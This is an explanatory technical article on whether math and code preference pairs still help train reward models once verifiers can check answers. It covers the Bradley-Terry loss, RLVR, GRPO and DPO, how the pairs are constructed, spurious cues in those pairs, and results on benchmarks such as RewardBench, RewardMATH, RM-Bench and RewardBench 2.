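# Math and code preference pairs in reward models when answers can be checked automatically

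## Reward models, verifiers and the question between them

A reward model is a neural network that gives an answer to a prompt a numerical score, which should be higher for better answers. Developers use these scores in post-training, which turns a language model that can only continue text into an assistant that follows instructions. Reward models became standard with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting comparisons of answers and fitting a reward model to them, and having the language model write new answers and adjusting it toward the ones that score well.

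An arithmetic problem has one right answer, and a Python function either passes its unit tests (small programs that run it on known inputs and compare the outputs) or fails them. A program that checks answers this way, called a verifier, can judge them without a model of human preferences. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it became a main stage of training for the reasoning models of 2025. Yet many general reward models, which are meant to score answers of every kind, still train on math and code comparisons alongside chat. Researchers disagree about what those comparisons still add.

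### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For the prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", the chosen answer might add 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and get 77, while the rejected one counts 1 as a prime and gets 78. On questions of tone or clarity, a person or another language model has to decide which answer is better. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook that math labels can be assigned without that judgment, because a correct solution ranks above an incorrect one.

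To get from comparisons to scores, the usual reward model relies on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, the probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimizes, over all the pairs,

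loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is σ(1.5), or 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and the correction to the model's weights would be several times larger.

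The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would do exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.5. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, where the policy is the language model in training. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt. A score of 2.0 does not mean that an answer is correct, and if both answers are wrong, one of them still scores higher.

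A preference reward model is an ordinary language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number at the last token of the answer. Its input is the prompt and the answer, without a reference solution. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert insists that a model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers is still a preference reward model, although the literature often calls it an "outcome reward model". He reserves that name for a network trained on single answers labeled right or wrong, which estimates at every token how likely the answer is to end up correct.

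### One objective, two sources of reward

When the reward model is ready, the policy writes answers and training pushes its average reward up. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. The standard objective is to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The second term, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from that copy. If the policy has become ten times as likely to give an answer as the starting model was, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, and an answer that scored 2.0 counts for 1.77. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate,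 and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

RLVR keeps this objective but replaces the learned score r(x, y) with a function v(x, y) that equals a constant α if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lambert and colleagues set α to 10 after pilot experiments. For the prime-number prompt, the verifier extracts the final number and compares it with 77. For code, it runs the tests and typically gives the reward only if every one passes, though some setups give partial credit. Lambert recalls that the group first meant to call these "ground truth" rewards, but code can be checkable without having a single true answer to compare it with.

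Many later reasoning runs drop the KL penalty. Lambert connects this with longer training runs, in which developers want the policy to explore, and with rewards that are less prone to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising after the answers stop improving. The size of β, the penalty's weight, therefore partly reflects how much developers trust their reward.

Unlike a reward model, a verifier needs a reference answer or a set of tests for each prompt before training begins, so it can replace a reward model only where these exist.

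### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Most of this training uses one of two reinforcement learning algorithms. The first, proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises or lowers the probability of each token in an answer according to its "advantage", which is how much better or worse the result was than expected. The expectation comes from a value model, a second network about as large as the policy, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO also limits the size of each update by having a token stop contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction.

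*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. To avoid this, many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, according to Lambert, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that discards any group without at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

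Learned scores hardly ever tie, so they give GRPO a training signal even when every answer in a group is correct. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with a reward model trained on answers that a rule had judged right or wrong. It presented graded scores as a benefit because they let GRPO reinforce some answers more strongly than others. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can turn small score differences into large advantages. Four correct answers with scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, about as strong a push as in the group with one right answer and three wrong ones. Whether this helps the policy depends entirely on what the difference of 0.01 reflects.

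Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no newly generated answers. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which makes it possible to compute a score for an answer from the policy itself. The score is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the starting model's, and DPO uses it in the Bradley-Terry loss. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also contrasts DPO with RLHF, where the pairs influence the policy through a reward model. Math and code pairs can therefore be useful to a developer who has no reward model.

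### The jobs of a reward model

Reward models are best known for supplying the reward in training, but they have other uses, and a verifier cannot replace them in every one.

| Job | What the reward model contributes | Is a reference answer or a test suite at hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | A score for each answer the policy writes | Yes, on math and code prompts selected for having one; no, on most chat prompts |
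| Best-of-N selection | A ranking of N answers to one prompt, of which the top one is kept | Seldom in real use: people who ask a question do not supply the answer, though programmers may have tests |
| Filtering data | A choice of which answers to fine-tune on | Depends on where the prompts come from |
| Starting point for PPO's value model | Its weights | The value model never sees one; a verifier's verdict reaches it only as a training target |

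People outside the companies can't easily tell how much best-of-N selection matters in practice. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, openly documented recipes for reasoning models did not commonly use a trained scoring model to pick among parallel answers, although Anthropic's announcement of Claude 4 mentioned the method. Several open recipes instead take a majority vote over the final answers. Voting requires no reward model, but a program must be able to tell which answers match, which is easy for numbers and much harder for essays or whole programs.

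In filtering, also known as rejection sampling, the model generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt and the developer fine-tunes it on the best. Lambert compares choosing the top answer for each prompt with choosing the top answers overall. In his example of the second method, one prompt contributes two answers, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and another contributes none because its best score is 0.6. He warns that this method can favor easy prompts. It is also risky because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another, whereas a verifier's results are comparable across prompts.

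The last use of a reward model is to provide the starting weights for PPO's value model, which has been the convention since InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. This convention can still apply when a verifier provides the reward. Tülu 3 took its reward from a checker but started its value model from a general reward model. GRPO has no value model, so it doesn't need a reward model for this purpose.

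### Two decisions

Whether math and code still belong in reward modeling involves two decisions that are often conflated. The first is whether to drop the learned score on checkable prompts, so that the policy's reward there comes only from the verifier. The second is whether to drop math and code pairs from the general reward model's training data. A developer can do the first without the second, and keep a reward model trained on plenty of math for best-of-N selection, for filtering, or for prompts that involve math but have no answer key, such as a request to explain a proof or review a piece of code. An experiment in which a verifier beats a learned reward on grade-school math is relevant to the first decision but leaves the second open. The second depends on whether training on math and code pairs makes a general reward model better at its remaining tasks when a verifier already supplies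 the reward wherever one is available.

The case for leaving the pairs out begins with Lambert's description of preferences as the tool for questions with no right answer, since math problems mostly have one. A reward model is a stand-in for what developers want, and he calls its accuracy on benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy", because the model learns to classify pairs and the real test is how good a policy it produces. Most setups now do without a learned reward on checkable prompts. If a checker also labeled the pairs, they hold no information about correctness on those prompts that the checker could not give directly and more reliably. On this view, the pairs train the reward model for a task it is mostly no longer used for, and they take space in the training mixture that could go to pairs on subjects that are harder to judge.

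The case for keeping the pairs draws on the right-hand column of the table. A reward model trained without math will still have to score math in chat prompts and in best-of-N selection, where there is no reference answer. Verifiers also reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, and checking the final answer does not detect a muddled derivation or code that passes its tests but is hard to maintain. Published recipes have not dropped learned rewards entirely. According to Lambert, the last stage of DeepSeek-R1, the open reasoning model released in January 2025, combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general use. Some developers also combine a verifier's verdict and a reward model's score on the same answer into a hybrid reward. The case for keeping the pairs assumes that a reward model can learn from them to recognize a correct answer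 without an answer key, rather than just learning what correct answers tend to look like.

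## How math and code pairs are made and what a reward model can learn from them

How developers build the pairs affects a good deal whether a reward model learns to recognize correct answers or only how they usually look. "Chosen" can mean that an answer matched a key, that nobody deliberately added a bug to it, that a person preferred it, or that another model scored it higher. The training data contains only the texts and their ranking, not the reason for the ranking, so the reward model can lower its loss by using anything in the texts that predicts the ranking.

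### Splitting sampled answers with a verifier

The most direct method uses problems with known answers. A language model writes several solutions to each problem, a verifier checks the final answers against the key, and the developer pairs a solution that passed with one that failed. Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Reasoning Model*, built much of their training data this way. They had two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, write several answers to each question from four collections, including Big-Math-RL and DAPO-Math. They added a pair whenever a question had both right and wrong answers.

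Suppose a model samples eight solutions to the prime-number problem and three of them reach the correct answer, 77. Pairing each correct solution with each of the five wrong ones gives 3 × 5 = 15 preference pairs. The eight solutions form 28 pairs in all, but the other 13 contain two correct or two wrong solutions, so they get no label. The 15 labeled pairs follow entirely from the eight pass/fail verdicts. Each correct solution appears in five pairs and each wrong one in three, so a reward model trained on all 15 can lower its loss by memorizing the eight solutions.

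Converting verdicts to pairs also loses information, because a pair records that one solution beats another but not that the first one is right. If all eight solutions pass, or all eight fail, there are no pairs, just as GRPO gets no signal from such a group. If k solutions pass, the number of pairs is k(8 − k), which peaks at 16 when half the solutions pass and drops to 7 when only one does. A developer who keeps every pair therefore gives the most weight to problems that the sampling model solves about half the time.

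On these problems, the pairs add no information beyond the verifier's verdicts, so they can only be useful for what a reward model learns by predicting those verdicts without seeing the correct answer. If a rejected solution counts 1 as a prime and the reward model learns to penalize that mistake, it has learned something it can use on other problems. But another rejected solution may stop mid-sentence because the sampling model ran out of tokens. The reward model can lower its loss just as well by penalizing unfinished answers or answers that lack the usual box around the final number.

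The choice of sampling models can also leave stylistic clues to the label. In Guo and colleagues' setup, the larger model probably wrote more than its share of the correct answers, which would make its style one such clue. They deleted the intermediate thinking from every answer, which at least removes the long, hesitant reasoning that models tend to produce on problems they get wrong. The verifier's mistakes also become errors in the labels.

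### Planted bugs and wrong steps

Developers can remove many surface cues by making the two answers almost identical. In Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset that Vezora published in 2024, a model adds a deliberate bug to a piece of code, and the correct and broken versions form the pair. For example, if a Python function should add up the numbers from 1 to n, the chosen version might return `sum(range(n + 1))` and the rejected one `sum(range(n))`, which leaves out n. The two versions have the same variable names and layout and nearly the same length, so a reward model has little else to learn from but the bug.

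The label here records which version had the bug inserted, so it doesn't require running a test. It usually matches what a test would show, but an inserted change can be harmless, and the original program may already have had a bug. The most obvious clue to the label is a comment, because a model asked to insert a bug will often explain it in the code. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that building the dataset includes removing such comments and swapping broken and corrected versions. A subtler clue probably remains, because bugs that a model inserts on purpose may be more alike than those programmers and models make by accident. A reward model could therefore become good at spotting only the inserted kind. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) says the pairs also involve readability and efficiency, though an inserted bug mostly tests correctness.

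Math-Step-DPO-10K, from a 2024 paper on step-by-step preference training, applies a similar idea inside a math solution. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as pairing correct steps of long solutions with erroneous alternatives. For the equation 3(x − 2) = 12, both answers might begin with 3x − 6 = 12, before the chosen one continues with 3x = 18 and the rejected one with 3x = 6. The label marks the chosen step as correct given the steps before it, so it shows where the rejected solution went wrong. A verifier that checks only final answers can't locate the error, and if a solution fails at the ninth step, the eight correct steps before it are labeled as rejected too. A weakness of step pairs is that the wording can reveal which step is correct if the correct and wrong steps come from different sources.

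### Labels from people and from other models

Many math and code requests have no answer key or tests, so developers can ask people to compare answers instead. HelpSteer3, an open dataset from 2025 with parts on STEM subjects and code, contains human judgments on a scale from −3 to 3, which shows both which answer the annotator preferred and how strongly. Professional annotators also wrote a reason for each judgment. The label shows which answer a person found better overall, and correctness is only part of that. An annotator who doesn't redo the calculation may go by length, formatting or a confident tone, and a reward model can learn to do the same.

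The strength of a preference is hard to use. Jiao and colleagues trained a judge to predict the score itself, converting their other labels, which were binary, to +2 and −2. Their larger model's average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 84.2% to 82.5%. They suggest that the model was learning to predict exact scores, while the evaluation only measured whether it could pick the better answer.

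The open dataset that most later work builds on, from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), takes most of its pairs from Magpie, a collection in which language models write both the questions and the answers. An existing reward model called ArmoRM scored Magpie's five answers to each question, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The label on a math pair therefore shows which answer ArmoRM scored higher, not which one a person or a verifier judged better. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly has learned to copy ArmoRM, including its errors.

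ArmoRM often rated answers by Llama 3 8B above those by models with 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a rating bias and subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores before selecting data. This bias should mostly cancel within a pair, since both answers come from the same model, but it still shows that ArmoRM's scores depended on more than quality.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) made the preference pairs in *CodePMP* without a judge. They collected code from GitHub, had a model describe what each piece does, and gave the description to two code models. They always labelled the 6.7-billion-parameter model's answer as chosen and the 1.3-billion-parameter model's as rejected, without testing either. Many of these labels must be wrong, since small models often write working code and larger ones often fail. Chosen and rejected answers had similar average lengths, but a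 reward model could still use the two models' different styles as a cue in every pair.

Pretraining on millions of such pairs still helped with math. After the same fine-tuning on math pairs, the pretraining raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 72.3% to 81.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model and from 87.8% to 92.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to continue the chosen code as ordinary text, and part of the gain came from this text training. When a small reward model picked the best of 32 answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, 34.4% of its picks were right after pretraining on the comparisons alone, 37.6% after the text training alone and 41.8% after both. So some of what the model learned from the comparisons carried over from code to math, but the text training contributed at least as much.

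### What real training mixtures contain

Published mixtures combine several kinds of label, often without separating them afterwards.

| Mixture | Pairs | Math and code | Where those labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 81,973 | 29,657 on math and 8,193 on coding | ArmoRM's scores |
| Guo and colleagues | About 420,000 | About 180,000, chiefly from questions with known answers, plus whatever the other sources contain | A rule-based verifier, for the 180,000 |
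| Chen, Li and colleagues | 72,146 | 47,682 marked as reasoning | ArmoRM (29,682), wrong steps (10,000), planted bugs (8,000) |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | About 109,000 | No breakdown by subject | Skywork's pairs, HelpSteer3, Math-Step-DPO-10K and Code-Preference-Pairs |

Liu and colleagues deliberately favored math and coding, which make up 46% of Skywork's pairs. They kept the top 30% of Magpie's pairs in math and in coding, ranked by the average score of the two answers, but only 10% of everything else. All three later mixtures include Skywork pairs, so a flaw in those pairs can affect all three.

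Chen, Li and colleagues found a serious problem in Magpie Ultra, a mostly math and code subset that makes up roughly 30% of the dataset. Every rejected answer in it contained a stray formatting token that marks the start of a chat message, and no chosen answer did. The rejected answers also tended to run over several turns of conversation, while the chosen ones had a single turn. A reward model can rank every pair in the subset correctly by detecting the token. Once the token alone produces a gap of 5 between the two scores, the loss on a pair is −log σ(5), or about 0.007, which leaves hardly any training signal for the mathematics. Chen, Li and colleagues removed the whole subset.

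The size of a mixture is a poor guide to what a model trains on. The 180,000 pairs from Guo and colleagues' other sources are 43% of their collection, but they supplied only one in eight of the training examples for the 32-billion-parameter judge; five in eight came from Skywork. The recipe for the 7-billion-parameter judge doesn't list them. The other source of new pairs in the collection was 80,000 prompts from Tülu 3, for which GPT-4o picked the better of two answers.

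RightDiff goes through even more filtering. Chen, Huang and colleagues had a large Qwen model judge each pair and kept only the pairs where it agreed with the label. They used 50,000 of these to teach a smaller model the format of a judgment. For reinforcement learning, they chose 5,000 more that the smaller model judged correctly two to six times out of eight. The agreement filter removes mislabeled pairs, but also correctly labeled pairs that are too hard for the Qwen model, and in math a judge may have the most to learn from those.

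### Why judges that reason train on checked pairs

Three of the four mixtures in the table belong to generative reward models, which write out a judgment before they pick a winner. These models could learn by imitating written judgments, but those are scarce and expensive. Reinforcement learning needs only the pair's label. The model reads both answers, writes out reasoning of any length and names a winner, and a program checks its choice against the label. This makes judging a task with a verifiable reward. Guo and colleagues, like Chen, Li and colleagues, give a reward of +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and train with GRPO.

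Pairs from a verifier are well suited to training a judge because their labels reflect a match with a known answer rather than one annotator's taste, which can lead training to punish the judge for sound reasoning. With a verifier, that happens only when the verifier was wrong. Developers can also make hundreds of thousands of these pairs without paying anyone to read them.

RM-R1 is the clearest example of judging without an answer key. Following its prompt, the model first decides whether a question calls for reasoning. If it does, the model writes its own solution and then compares the two answers with it, so its ability to judge depends heavily on its ability to solve the problem. On the math part of RM-Bench, a test set with subtle errors in the wrong answers, the version of RM-R1 that started from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 83.9%. A version of the same size that trained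 on the same pairs but started from an ordinary chat model reached 67.0%. On code the difference was under two points. The pairs may have taught both versions how to judge, but the one that started from a reasoning model was already much better at solving math problems.

Guo and colleagues trained a second set of judges on the same pairs and from the same starting models. These judges named the winner without reasoning first. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, another reward model benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 79.5% without reasoning and 90.0% with it, and the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 90.9% and 98.3%. An ordinary reward model is closer to the judges that did not reason, because it outputs a single number and cannot work through a solution first, so it probably relies more on how an answer looks than a judge that reasons does.

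A judge that needs no answer key can select among answers and supply a training reward when the correct answer is unknown, which a verifier can't do. In best-of-N selection on MATH, with eight answers per problem, a majority vote was right 86.8% of the time and a perfect selector would have been right 91.7%. Guo and colleagues' larger judge reached 90.4%, closing about three quarters of that gap, by comparing the answers in a knockout tournament. Each problem took seven comparisons, each run eight times, for a total of 56 long judgments that majority voting doesn't need. To produce a training reward, the policy wrote eight answers to each question, the judge compared each answer with four others chosen at random, and the results were converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. Trained on these ratings alone, a 7-billion-parameter model improved steadily on two tests of science and general knowledge.

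But a judge can pick the right answer without finding the error. A guess between two answers is right half the time, and the reward then strengthens whatever reasoning came before it. Chen, Huang and colleagues measured how often a judge picked the right answer without citing differences that matched a reference list. For their 8-billion-parameter judge, the figure was 11.5% before reinforcement learning and 21.6% after training on the labels alone. With that training, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on the more subtle RM-Bench. They then multiplied the reward for a correct pick by the share of the reference list that the judge had covered, so a correct pick that covers half the list gets 0.5 and a wrong pick gets nothing. This reduced the figure to 5.1%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because language models wrote the reference lists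 and did the matching, and they combine results from all subjects. Still, the changes are in the direction one would expect if labels alone let the judge use shortcuts.

### What happens without the pairs

Training the same reward model with and without its math and code pairs would be the obvious way to test what they contribute. The ablations in *Reward Reasoning Model*, RM-R1 and RightDiff vary the training procedure instead. Guo and colleagues' smaller judge comes closest to such a test, since its training recipe omits the verifier-split pairs. It still picked the correct answer in 88.0% of pairs from MATH. The larger judge, which did train on verifier-split pairs, scored 94.3%, but it is more than four times the size. The smaller judge also trained on some math, because most of its training examples came from Skywork.

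Jiao and colleagues trained a judge on HelpSteer3, Skywork's pairs, Code-Preference-Pairs and Math-Step-DPO-10K, and removed these datasets one at a time. The judge first picks the one to three criteria that matter most for a question and notes possible problems, then rereads both answers with those in mind. The figures below are average accuracies over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, which broadly tests helpfulness and harmlessness.

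| Training data | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All four datasets | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Without Code-Preference-Pairs | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| Without Math-Step-DPO-10K | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Without HelpSteer3 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| Without Skywork's pairs | 80.3 | 82.0 |

The specialized math and code datasets matter least. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the broader datasets already cover part of what the code pairs teach. They take the loss from removing the math pairs as a sign that complex reasoning needs data from its own field, but their detailed results only partly support this. For the larger judge, removing the math pairs caused the biggest drop on RMB, at 2.1 points, compared with 0.9 on RM-Bench, which has far more math. Either practice at finding a wrong step helps a judge with general questions, or differences of this size are partly noise. With one figure per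 setting, it is hard to tell which.

The experiment also can't show how a judge would perform without any math or code pairs. When Jiao and colleagues removed Math-Step-DPO-10K, the much larger set of math pairs from Skywork remained. When they removed Skywork's pairs, they also removed the judge's only safety data. They removed HelpSteer3 as a whole, so there are no separate results for its STEM and code parts.

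## What reasoning scores on reward model benchmarks measure

Jiao and colleagues evaluated each training mixture by the resulting judge's accuracy on benchmarks, as most studies of what the pairs contribute do. A benchmark is also a set of pairs, and if its right and wrong answers differ in style as well as correctness, a reward model can score well with the same shortcuts that lower its training loss.

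### RewardBench's reasoning category

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has almost 3,000 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. The reasoning category contains 447 math pairs and 984 code pairs. The math problems come from MATH by way of PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of model-written solutions with a label on each step. In the math pairs, the chosen answer is the human-written reference solution and the rejected one is a wrong solution from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. The code pairs cover 164 programming problems in six languages. Each contains a working program and a copy with a bug, which often differ by only one or two tokens.

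The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the pair right if the chosen answer scores higher, so guessing yields 50%. There are fewer math pairs than code pairs, but each group makes up half of the reasoning score, so one math pair counts as much as 2.2 code pairs.

The separate results for math and code are more informative than the combined score. An OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters ranked 95.1% of the math pairs correctly but only about 60% of the code pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, scored 67.3% on math and about 98% on code. The much smaller OpenAssistant model is unlikely to be better at competition math than GPT-4 Turbo. More likely, it learned to prefer solutions that look human-written. On the code pairs, which lack that cue, it did little better than guessing.

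Some very low scores are further evidence of this. Another OpenAssistant reward model scored the chosen solution higher in just 4.3% of the math pairs. A model that can't judge the math at all should be right about 50% of the time. To be wrong this consistently, the model must have responded to some feature that separates the human solutions from GPT-4's in nearly every pair, and scored the wrong solution higher because of it.

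Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the format of the reasoning pairs may contain such spurious cues. They had tried to guard against reward models' tendency to favor long answers by making sure that chosen answers were about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. A reward model that favors short answers could therefore gain an advantage.

ArmoRM, whose scores supply most of the labels in Skywork's pairs, reached 98.7% on the math pairs, the best result in the paper. This is weak support for those labels because the result could reflect a preference for human-looking solutions, which would not help on pairs where one model wrote both answers.

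### One right solution against nine wrong ones

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, found several faults in the math pairs. People skip steps that language models write out, so the human-written and model-written solutions in a pair look different whether or not they are correct. Each problem also has only one wrong solution, which makes it a weak test. Kim and colleagues also cite research that found about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K to be wrong.

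RewardMATH, a replacement for RewardBench's math pairs, compares one correct solution with nine wrong ones from a range of models. The correct solution was written by a human and then rewritten by GPT-4, so it no longer stands out as human. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, so guessing yields 10%. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on models specialized in math, reports that accuracy on RewardBench's math pairs had passed 95%, while most reward models scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH.

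Part of that drop is due to the stricter format. If a reward model gets 95% of single comparisons right and the nine comparisons are independent, it ranks the correct solution above all nine wrong ones 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% of the time. The comparisons actually share the correct solution's score, which pushes the figure up, so the format alone can't explain a fall to 30%. By the same calculation, a model that scores 30% on RewardMATH gets at most about 87.5% of single comparisons right. That is well above chance, so the model detects something about correctness, but less than its RewardBench score suggested.

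The 1.4-billion-parameter model fell furthest, scoring below a reward model on RewardMATH that had come last on RewardBench. Apart from the GPT-4 family, most language models acting as judges scored close to zero because they gave right and wrong solutions the same rating, and a tie earns no credit.

Kim and colleagues also optimized policies against the reward models. The policies' math results correlated strongly with RewardMATH scores and hardly at all with scores on RewardBench's math pairs. Reward models with higher RewardMATH scores were also less prone to over-optimization when selection pressure increased.

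### Controlling for style

Another way to remove the cue is to have one model write both answers. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) sampled several GPT-4o answers to each math and code problem, checked them against reference answers or unit tests, and kept one that passed and one that failed. They then had GPT-4o write each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In math, the correct and wrong answers in each style differ in length by no more than four tokens on average.

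The benchmark compares every correct version with every wrong version, which gives nine comparisons per problem. In three of them, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and Liu and colleagues call the average accuracy on these three "hard" accuracy. A leading Skywork reward model had a hard accuracy of 46.6% across all subjects, which is worse than guessing. RM-R1's 17-point gain in math from starting with a reasoning model, described earlier, was measured on this benchmark, so style is unlikely to explain it.

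*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, presents Preference Proxy Evaluations. Its correctness part has 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled answers each, all with labels that a program can verify. This is close to best-of-N selection, where a reward model scores many answers from the same source. The prompts come from five existing tests, including MATH and the coding test MBPP. Developers also use these tests to evaluate policies, so a reward model may have seen the problems before, and a correlation with policy results on the same tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

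A benchmark with matched styles still has only one wording of each question. In *rewordbench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues made small changes to the inputs of existing benchmarks, and the scores of some top reward models fell to well below chance.

### RewardBench 2's math questions

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, consists mostly of questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. Its 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. It has no code category.

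The math part has 183 questions, ranging from school geometry and physics to college calculus, combinatorics and chemistry. Eight models, some specialized in math, each wrote five answers per question. The most common final answer became the provisional key, and a small Llama model judged which answers matched it, because exact matching fails when equivalent answers differ in rounding, units or phrasing. Malik and colleagues then put together a set of one correct and three incorrect answers for each question and checked every set by hand, since they found that even the best language models made mistakes in grading. In one example, about a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, the correct answer calls the triangle acute and scalene, and the three wrong ones call it obtuse.

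The reward model must rank the correct answer first of four, so guessing yields 25%. Right and wrong answers come from the same pool of models, so the reward model can't separate them by whether a human or a machine wrote them. The provisional key is set by majority vote. If most of the models get a question wrong, the key is wrong too and the question presumably drops out at the manual check, so the set leans toward questions that models of 2024 could usually answer.

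In the paper's most recent results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary reward model, has the highest average over all six categories at 84.1%, and it scored 77.6% in math. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge, had the best math score at 89.8%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.2%. Judges that can work out the answer had a clear lead in math even though they trailed overall, which fits the results for reasoning judges in the previous section. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

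There are 183 questions, so each is worth about half a point, and a score near 70% has a standard error of 3.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of about 22 questions over the Skywork model is unlikely to be chance, but a difference of two or three points could easily be.

### The base model matters more than the pairs

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models, varying the starting model, training settings and preference pairs. They used Tülu 3's mixture of about 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o and Skywork's smaller mixture, which favors math and coding. For each combination, the table shows the math score of the model that did best overall.

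| Starting model | Tülu's pairs | Skywork's pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 62.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 63.4 | 57.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 64.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | not listed | not listed | 69.9 |

No mixture is consistently better. Skywork's mixture, which has many math and coding pairs, is associated with lower scores for the Tülu models and higher scores for Llama and Qwen. The largest gap, 7.1 points for Qwen, mostly disappears when the training length changes, so little of it seems to come from the data. The Qwen model in the first column was trained on Tülu's pairs for two passes. With one pass, it scored 70.5, slightly below the 71.6 with Skywork's pairs.

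The starting model has a more consistent effect. Qwen's models are strong at math, and the best 7-billion-parameter reward models built on Qwen outscored the ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama and Tülu models. Even a reward model trained from Qwen's raw pretrained model scored 68.3, compared with 61.2 for one trained from Llama's. Most of what the math score measures seems to have been in the network before it was trained on any preference pairs.

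That weakens the case for adding ever more math pairs but doesn't show that a reward model can do without them. The experiment compared two large general mixtures, neither of which was the other with the math removed. Without a code category, it also can't show how the coding pairs affected the judging of code.

### Selecting answers and training a policy

To test what RewardBench 2 scores predict, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests, including the math tests GSM8K and MATH and the coding test HumanEval+. The answers came from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the average score of the answers it picked. The math score predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well, so it partly makes up for the benchmark's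 lack of a code category.

The 0.87 correlation was measured under favorable conditions. The reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. The policy was also deliberately fairly weak, because when stronger models wrote the answers, too many of the 16 were correct for the choice among them to matter much. The strength of the relationship is unknown for a strong policy on hard questions, where selection would be most useful.

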